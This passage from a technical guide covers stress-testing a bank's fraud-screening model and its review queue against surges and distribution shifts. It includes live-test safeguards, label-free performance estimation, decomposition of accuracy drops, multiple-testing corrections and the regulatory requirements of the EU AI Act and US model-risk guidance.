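The hypothesis states what should happen, so that everyone can recognise a surprise. For a drain test, the hypothesis is that users will notice nothing. If they do notice, engineers find out why and schedule another test to verify the repair. Meta also listed in advance which kinds of damage it would accept. It would tolerate brief service errors, but not lost data, permanent damage to buildings or equipment, or lasting effects beyond one region.

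DoorDash warns that a single fraud rule with too broad a condition can affect thousands of legitimate users within seconds. A limit on the number of people exposed to a test is therefore safer than a limit on how many minutes it runs.

Automatic stopping needs measures that respond quickly, such as the longest wait, the length of the queue and the share of payments that the fallback rule decides. Missed fraud won't work as a trigger if the labels take a month to arrive. The limits should allow for a delay before the test stops. If volume doubled in the running example, each extra hour of testing would add an average of 25 flags to the backlog, and the reviewers would need half a day to clear those flags.

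Checking more often also creates more chances for a false alarm. Uber tried a statistical test designed for continuous monitoring and found that it gave false alarms just over 30% of the time. The test treated every session as independent, although sessions by the same user tend to be alike. A version that accounted for this similarity cut the rate to 5%. Payments on the same card also tend to be alike, so a fraud team is likely to have the same problem.

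The means of ending a test has to work while the system is under strain. During its work on power cuts, Meta found that shutdown signals also stopped the software coordinating the shutdown, which left other services running with nothing to stop them. Engineers fixed this by making the coordinating software ignore those signals. Similarly, the switch that ends a fraud test shouldn't depend on the routing system being tested. Overload can outlast its cause, so returning the traffic may not be enough. The plan should also specify which work to reject or postpone.

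On-call staff who know about a test can stop it for reasons that no metric captures, such as a news report of a real attack. But if everyone knows the date, reviewers may clear their backlog the day before, which would make the test easier than a real shock. One solution is to tell reviewers that tests take place but give the date only to the people who can stop a test.

### When imposing a shock is wrong

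Testing a live system can do far more harm when it delays a diagnosis or wrongly refuses a disability payment than when it slows a web page for a few minutes, and stopping the test doesn't undo that harm. In the model of hospital scans described earlier, a missed patient in a very busy clinic waited hours longer than a flagged one. If a hospital moved scans between clinics to reproduce that delay, it would make sick people wait longer for the sake of the test.

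The best argument for a live shock is that a surge will come sooner or later, and an untested hospital may then harm more people. This justifies the test only if no safer one could find the same weakness. Even then, most of the patients it puts at risk are not the ones it will help. It seems right to rule out a live shock wherever people can't reverse an error or wouldn't notice it in time. The case for protecting people who claim benefits is stronger because they can't take their claim to a competitor.

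Medical errors are often noticed too late. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, warn that significant harm may have happened before clinicians realise that a model has got worse. Automatic stopping depends on monitoring, but they cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

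Silent running, in which doctors or caseworkers decide as usual and never see the model's output, can replace much of a live shock. To test the staff, a hospital can hold a drill with past cases, as long as it brings in extra people so that no real patient waits.

It can also prepare to measure a surge that nobody caused, such as the next flu season. Dolin and colleagues propose treating this as a formal test of the hypothesis

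M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where M₀ is the model's performance before the change, M₁ is its performance afterwards, and τ is the largest drop that clinicians would accept. If the data reject the hypothesis, the hospital looks for the groups of patients responsible and collects more labels for them. The hospital can't choose the size or date of such a surge, but it harms nobody by measuring it.

Fraud screening falls somewhere in between, since a held card can leave someone unable to pay for medicine. The test with two review teams is fairly mild because it keeps the model and threshold the same, so it doesn't cause anyone's payment to be flagged. However, some people will wait longer, and hurried reviewers may make more mistakes.

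### Judging performance before the labels arrive

Whether a surge is natural or deliberate, the tester wants to know how well the model is performing before the labels arrive. The usual method is to reweight the reference data so that its inputs resemble current ones. Suppose the recorded online share of payments has risen from 10% to 40%, and reweighting gives a false-flag rate of 8%. That estimate is correct if customers really have moved online. But a failed lookup could cause the same rise by marking a third of in-store payments as online, and then the estimate could be badly wrong.

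Leest and colleagues measured this problem using their example of the music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. They created one change by adding more subscribers who listened little, and another by setting the activity of a random half of subscribers to zero, to imitate the failed join. They then estimated the model's F1 without using current labels. The table gives the average error of these estimates over 30 draws. F1 ranges from 0 to 1.

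| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting gives more weight to past subscribers with no activity, many of whom had lost interest and left. That is right if today's subscribers have lost interest too, but wrong if they are listening as much as ever and the join has dropped the records of their listening.

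*Optimal transport* pairs current records with labelled old ones so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible, then gives each current record its partner's label. This assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not, which fits a failed join but not a real drop in listening. When subscribers really listen less, the method gives them the labels of more loyal people and misses the rise in departures. If a failed join and a real drop happen together, each method does worse than assuming that nothing has changed.

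Leest and colleagues' solution is to reproduce the two changes separately:

1. Record how the software produced each input, for example whether a join succeeded, how old a stored count was, and which version of the code calculated it.
2. Damage the labelled reference data in the same way. If a join now fails for half of all subscribers, set the activity of a random half of the reference subscribers to zero.
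3. Reweight the reference data using only inputs that the fault didn't affect, such as age and country. If failures strike at random, the records with a successful join can also supply the affected inputs.
4. Run the model on the damaged, reweighted data and compare its predictions with the known labels.

They tested this on twelve benchmark datasets and three datasets that covered changes over time, adding faults of their own. With missing inputs, the new method's average error in F1 on the benchmark datasets was 2.6 points out of 100, compared with 4.0 for reweighting, 12.2 for optimal transport and 4.8 for assuming no change. For the music service, the figures were 6.8, 9.9, 15.7 and 11.2, in the same order. The new method usually did best, but in predicting loan defaults its error was 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for assuming no change.

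The method can also estimate what a repair would achieve by running the same test with one fault removed. In a twelve-week trial on the music data with five added faults, repairing the most conspicuous fault first would often have gained little. In week 6, for example, the join to subscribers' profiles failed for a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a changed table of payment types would have helped most. In week 12, refreshing an out-of-date record of listening would have lowered F1.

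In week 8 of the same trial, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance as the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled. Reweighting by unaffected inputs assumes that people who are alike on those inputs still behave as they did before, and a shock can easily make that assumption false. The labels that would have revealed the problem took 37 days to arrive.

The main experiments were also easier than real life, because the researchers knew which faults they had introduced. In another experiment with four faults at once, the errors grew when the method had information about fewer of them. Nobody has yet tried the method on faults that arose naturally in a working system.

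A live shock test will probably produce the mixed case. A surge brings different customers and may also overload the database that counts their recent payments, so the population can change at the same time as the data becomes unreliable. The fraud team should therefore record the age of every input. It shouldn't use the new method's accuracy estimates to decide when to stop the test, because their errors are too large. With missing inputs, the estimates were off by an average of 1.7 points on the benchmark datasets and 3.0 for the music service, while the reviewers in the running example can absorb a rise of only about half a point in the false-flag rate.

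### A checklist for one live test

The list uses the test that sends all online payments to team A.

1. Run the same change in a replay and then silently, and repair whatever fails.
2. Write down the prediction. Over three days, team A should get about 374 flags a day for 350 places, leaving about 72 waiting at the end.
3. List who could be harmed, and cancel the test if the bank couldn't put an error right.
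4. Set the stopping limits, such as 150 waiting flags or any flag that has waited a full day. Chance alone should rarely bring the backlog to 150.
5. Practise the way back by restoring the even split and passing team A's oldest flags to team B. Time how long it takes.
6. Put someone on duty who can stop the test without using the routing system.
7. Begin with 15% online payments, which should just fill team A's day, and go to 20% only if the queue behaves as predicted.
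8. Keep measuring after the test until the backlog has gone, which should take about a day and a half, and check the decisions again once the fraud labels arrive.

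## Reading the results and deciding what to do

The live test with two review teams compares one result with one prediction. Most tests produce dozens of results, one for each shock size and remedy, and someone has to use them to decide what to do about the system.

### A curve instead of a score

The table shows how much fraud the system in the running example stops on the first day of a surge, assuming reviewers take flags in order of arrival and payments go through while their flags wait. The simple rule is the fallback described earlier, which blocks payments above 500 euros and catches 30% of fraud. The last column shows how much fraud a perfect model could stop with the same 700 reviews a day.

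| Volume | Learned system | Simple rule | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 30% | 100% |
| 1.5 times normal | 57% | 30% | 100% |
| 2 times normal | 43% | 30% | 100% |
| 3 times normal | 29% | 30% | 100% |
| 4 times normal | 22% | 30% | 88% |

The system's average over the five volumes is 46%, which is of very little use to a manager. The curve shows that the system loses nothing until volume is about 8% above normal, and then gets worse quickly. A tester should place several test sizes close to such a bend, because a small error in the forecast matters most there. A tester can also set a tolerated loss and read off the largest shock that stays within it, which gives the same kind of answer as the certificate α*.

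The bend in the volume curve also moves as the share of online payments changes. When that share is 20%, the system is over capacity even at normal volume, so the tester needs a separate curve for each of several shares.

Comparing the system with a simple rule shows whether the model is still worth using. On the first day, the simple rule stops more fraud once volume reaches about 2.9 times normal. The learned system does worse on later days. On the second day of a doubling, the reviewers start with 600 old flags and reach only 100 new ones, so they stop about 6% of that day's fraud before the day ends. The simple rule still stops 30%, but the tester should also count the genuine large purchases it blocks.

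The comparison with a perfect model shows how much of the loss is unavoidable. At four times the normal volume, there are 800 frauds but the bank can review only 700 payments, so at least 100 frauds go unreviewed whichever model it buys. In practice the unavoidable loss is larger, because some frauds look exactly like genuine payments.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measure the avoidable part with the *relative regret*:

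relative regret = (error of the old model on the new cases / lowest error that any model of the same type could achieve on them) − 1

Suppose the error rate of a lender's model rises from 10% to 18% after a shock, and a model trained on plenty of the new cases would have an error rate of 15%. The relative regret is 18 / 15 − 1, or 20%. Five of the eight extra percentage points arise because the new cases are harder to predict, and a better model could remove at most the other three.

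Liu and colleagues measured relative regret on five datasets that researchers often use to test models on different demographic groups. They trained a model on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. The relative regret was small, so the model was nearly as good for the smallest group as a model of its type could be. A tester who saw only a drop in accuracy could have spent months retraining the model for very little gain.

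### Splitting a drop into its causes

In the running example, a rise in the online share to 40% takes the false-flag rate from 5% to 8%. Suppose that the model also begins to flag 20% of legitimate online payments instead of 14%, perhaps because new online customers shop in ways that used to be typical of thieves. The overall rate becomes

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4%

The change in mix accounts for 3.0 of the 5.4 extra points, and the change within online payments accounts for the other 2.4. The system now produces 1,179 flags a day, 529 more than normal. The change in mix adds 294 of the extra flags, and the change within online payments adds 235.

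Neither repair is enough alone. If retraining brought the online rate back to 14%, there would still be 944 flags and capacity for only 700. If customers returned to the shops but the online rate stayed at 20%, there would be about 709 flags, and the backlog would keep growing slowly.

This split uses the new mix to calculate the second part, as does the standard formula in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025). If the tester uses the old mix instead, with only 10% of payments online, the rise from 14% to 20% adds 0.6 points and the change in mix adds 4.8. Both calculations are correct, because 1.8 of the points arise only when the two changes happen together and can be counted in either part. The tester should therefore say which mix the split uses, and also report the rise from 14% to 20%, which does not depend on that choice.

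The split also depends on how finely the tester divides the cases. If the bank records which customers are new, the tester may find that an apparent concept shift within online payments is actually a change in the mix of new and existing customers.

### The general method

With many variables, some of the new cases may resemble nothing in the reference data, so nobody can say how the model would have done on them before the shock. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the old and new relations between input and outcome only on inputs that are common in both periods. They define a shared distribution S, whose density is

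s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the densities of the inputs before and after the shift. If R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's average loss on input x before and after, the total change splits into three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The three brackets on the right point to different repairs:

- A large first part means that familiar but difficult cases have become more common. Giving them more weight in training may be enough.
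- If the middle part is large, the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. The team needs new labels, or an extra variable that explains the difference.
- The last part covers cases that were rare or absent before. The team has to collect examples of them.

The tester cannot draw cases directly from S, so they reweight the old and new data to match it. The weights come from a second model, trained to tell old cases from new ones. If there are equal numbers of both, an old case's weight is its estimated probability of being new, and a new case's weight is its estimated probability of being old. The average weight is therefore highest for the kinds of cases that the second model finds equally likely to be old or new. The tester then uses these weights to average the actual losses.

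For the two payment channels, S is about 82% in-store and 18% online. The three parts are 0.8, 1.1 and 3.5 points. The 1.1 points are the part due to concept shift, compared with 2.4 in the simple split. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions changed little when they defined S in other ways, but this example shows that the exact numbers are less reliable than the diagnosis.

The researchers tested the method on census data, with a model that predicts whether someone has a job. A model trained on people in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between input and outcome. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland without training on any data from that state.

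Two other experiments used training data with too many young people. When the data contained nobody over 25, the method attributed the drop in accuracy to unfamiliar cases, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but scarce, more of the drop came from familiar cases, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers knew the right diagnosis because they had created the shifts, so real shocks will probably be harder to diagnose.

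The method can also show why a remedy fails. Cai and colleagues examined a technique that makes a neural network represent old and new satellite images so similarly that another network cannot reliably tell them apart. The technique reduced the accuracy lost to unfamiliar-looking images, but the link between the representation and the correct label became less stable, so overall accuracy on the new images did not improve.

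All of this requires labels from after the shift, so in fraud screening a full diagnosis may come weeks after the shock.

### Which cause is more common

Liu and colleagues applied the same method to tables of census and traffic data, which have the same row-and-column format as data banks use. Concept shift explained over half of the drop in accuracy in 87% of the 169 pairs of old and new populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives the share of pairs mainly due to concept shift as 80%.) Zeng, Liu and colleagues later examined 7,650 pairs in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y\|X-Shifts* and again found concept shift more common in tables, whereas changes in the inputs dominated in images. Unlike a photograph, which usually contains what a person needs to label it, a table may leave out something important.

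This is a problem for tests that only reweight stored cases, since reweighting assumes there is no concept shift. But most of the real shifts that Liu and colleagues describe in detail are between places, such as New York and Bogotá. In their one example over time, from 2010 to 2017, accuracy fell 6.4 points, and concept shift explained only 13% of the drop. A sudden shock at one bank may resemble either kind of shift, so it makes sense to test each change of mix twice, once with the old error rates within each group and once with worse ones.

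The cause also affects which model to choose. When the researchers created a shift purely in age, models that were more accurate on the old data were usually more accurate on the new data too (R² = 0.84). Between California and Puerto Rico, where concept shift explained 89% of a 10.3-point drop, the relation was weak (R² = 0.19). Adding a variable for English proficiency cut that drop to 2.1 points, so collecting another variable can help more than trying another algorithm.

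An average can also hide a large loss in one subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* proposes first checking whether each kind of shift has produced a subgroup with a large drop in performance, and only then looking for the variables responsible. The user must choose beforehand the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop that matter, which is wise because anyone who searches long enough will find some small group that did badly.

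### False alarms and exaggerated failures

The same problem affects a long list of scenarios. Suppose a tester runs 20 scenarios that do no harm and tests each at the 5% level. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Scenarios that reuse the same reference data are usually not independent, so the true chance of at least one false alarm may well be lower, but the expected number is still one.

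The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, tests each scenario at 5% / 20, or 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, however the results are related, but it makes real failures harder to detect. If a scenario's false-flag rate has a 95% margin of 0.9 points, only a change of about 1.4 points or more would count as significant after the correction. The test could easily miss a one-point rise, which adds 98 flags a day, nearly twice what the reviewers can absorb.

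Testing whether the system stays within a stated limit is usually more useful than testing whether it has changed. The reviewers can keep up as long as the model flags at most about 5.5% of legitimate payments. If a test on 10,000 legitimate payments gives 5.2%, the 95% margin is about 0.4 points, so the true rate could be above the limit and the result is not yet a pass. With 40,000 payments, the margin would be 0.2 points and the same rate would pass.

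If the system must pass every scenario in this way, adding scenarios doesn't make it easier for a bad system to pass, because a system that truly fails one scenario can pass overall only if the test for that scenario gives the wrong result. Adding scenarios does make a good system more likely to fail one by chance, in which case the tester can collect more data for that scenario.

Picking the worst of many noisy results overstates how bad it is, as in the searches for the worst mix. Suppose 20 independent scenarios all have a true false-flag rate of 8%, each measured with the 0.9-point margin. The highest estimate will be about 8.9% on average, and managers who relied on it would prepare for over 80 more flags a day than they would get. The solution is again to measure that scenario on fresh data. The best of several remedies needs the same check, because picking the best result also favors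 lucky ones.

### Do the tests predict real failures?

A test result may not apply to the next version of the same model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary photographs, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between models. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on one kind of damaged image was hard to predict from its accuracy on ordinary images or on other kinds of damage.

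A more practical case involved ten models that detect eye disease in diabetic patients. These models also differed only in random numbers, but their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set.

These experiments changed the images themselves, but a change of mix can expose similar differences. Suppose a retrained fraud model flags 4.5% of legitimate in-store payments and 9.5% of legitimate online ones, for an overall rate of 5%, the same as the old model's. At a 40% online share, it would produce 797 flags a day, compared with the old model's 944. Retraining could just as easily increase the number of flags, so the team should repeat its shock tests after every retraining, even if the code and the average accuracy stay the same.

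A system that handles artificial changes well may still fail on real ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues found that image classifiers' robustness to artificial changes, such as altered pixels, was at best a weak predictor of their robustness to natural shifts. Training on more diverse data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts. Reweighting real payments is less artificial than altering pixels, but the finding is still a reason for caution when relying on generated cases.

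Recent work has not settled whether a system that fails a stress test will later fail in use. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have used stress tests to reveal underspecification in medical imaging, language tasks and clinical prediction. It responds by building doctors' experience into the model. This treats the weakness as real but doesn't show that it leads to failures in use.

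The more direct evidence comes from a few comparisons described earlier, such as Thompson, Fergus and colleagues' 2025 check of a queueing model against hospital scans, and the worst-case search for the sepsis model. Both came fairly close to the real results, although the sepsis search relied on knowing the second hospital's testing rate. This is encouraging for those two methods, but to find out how well shock tests work in general, companies would have to record their predictions before real surges and publish both the accurate and the inaccurate ones.

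### Choosing a response

Whether to raise the threshold or add reviewers depends on which extra payments the model flags. The table compares two shocks. In the first, online payments reach 40%, the model flags 20% of the legitimate ones, and the bank responds by raising the threshold for online payments only. In the second, described earlier, fraud rises to 6%. The scores are distributed as in the flag-quota example.

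| | More online payments, with more false alarms | Fraud at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 1,179 | 950 |
| Extra reviews needed to check them all | 479 | 250 |
| Extra frauds missed if a higher threshold cuts flags to 700 | 15 | 48 |
| Extra reviews per fraud found | 32 | 5 |

In the first case, reviewers would check 32 more payments to find each extra fraud, and raising the threshold would also spare hundreds of honest customers a day. In the second, one in five extra reviews would find a fraud, so hiring reviewers is probably worth the money. A bank that knows what a review and a missed fraud cost can make the same comparison for any shock.

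Retraining makes sense if the split shows a large concept shift, labels will arrive before the shock ends, and the shock will last long enough to justify the effort. Retraining won't shorten a queue caused purely by volume.

A fallback is most useful when the curve falls steeply or when the computers may fail before the staff do. The bank could start blocking payments above 500 euros as soon as a backlog forms, even if the learned system still outperforms that simple rule, and keep the reviewers working on the rest. It should test this combination too, because an untested fallback may not work.

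A monitoring trigger should go off before the bend in the curve. In the running example, the queue starts to grow when online payments reach about 15% of the total. If the online share has a standard deviation of 1 point on ordinary days, as assumed earlier, a trigger at 13% would give a false alarm only about once in two years. This trigger would miss a change within online payments, so the bank also needs one on the share of online payments that the model flags. The flagged share is normally about 15%, and the shock in the first column raises it to 21%. The bank can measure both shares without waiting for fraud labels.

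Sometimes the right decision is not to deploy the system. The case for this is strongest when a plausible shock causes irreversible harm and no remedy brings that harm within the limit. Not deploying is also reasonable when a simple rule does about as well in ordinary conditions and better in a shock. A narrower launch may be possible, for example with in-store payments only.

### What the law requires

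Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Under the article, back-up plans are one way to achieve this, and developers must address feedback loops in systems that keep learning after launch.

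The EU AI Act sets no pass mark for robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret "appropriate" robustness to mean that a system is as resilient as possible given its purpose and the state of the art, with some remaining risk allowed. They point out that the Act does not define "consistent" performance or explain how to measure it, and they want technical standards to do both.

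The variance of accuracy over time would be a poor measure of how a system handles shocks. If a system is 95% accurate on 361 days and 75% accurate on the other four, the standard deviation over the year is only about 2 points. That could look acceptable even though accuracy fell by 20 points on the days that mattered.

Nolte and colleagues also stress that the Act covers whole systems, whereas robustness research mostly covers models. They argue that developers must assess each component and then combine the results. The Act requires both technical and organisational measures for robustness, and the organisational ones could plausibly include having enough reviewers. On this reading, testing the model alone would not be enough.

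These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites delays in preparing the technical standards. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

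The fraud-screening system would probably be exempt altogether. A Bank of Finland presentation says the high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. Mondaq's *high risk ai in financial services* adds that fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, so a bank that also used the scores to decide who gets a loan might not be exempt.

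American bank supervisors leave even more to the banks' judgment. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies expect banks to monitor whether a model still works as products, clients and market conditions change, and to consider adjusting or rebuilding it if its results fall too far outside the bank's own performance thresholds. They also recommend review by independent experts who can raise objections and have enough influence to get changes made.

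The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as simple deterministic rules, so a bank could follow it closely for the fraud model and never examine the fallback that takes over when the model times out.

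### Writing the pass rule

Neither text gives a number, so the organisation has to choose one. The rule should limit the harm itself rather than the drop in accuracy, which researchers often use to measure robustness. A useless model can pass a limit on the drop, since one that never flags anything detects 0% of fraud before, during and after every shock. Nolte and colleagues also warn that a model can look more robust under some accuracy measures than under others, so the team should choose the measure before seeing any results.

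The scenario sheet for the November sale already contains such a rule: the backlog must never exceed 1,400 flags and must be gone after 14 days. With 700 reviews a day, the system fails it. To pass the full-size version on average, the bank would need at least 919 reviews a day during the four days of the sale and 750 a day for the two weeks after it, plus a margin for bad luck. The managers know the date six weeks ahead, so they have time to hire. If they can't hire enough people, they could raise the threshold for online payments during the sale, after testing how much fraud that would let through.
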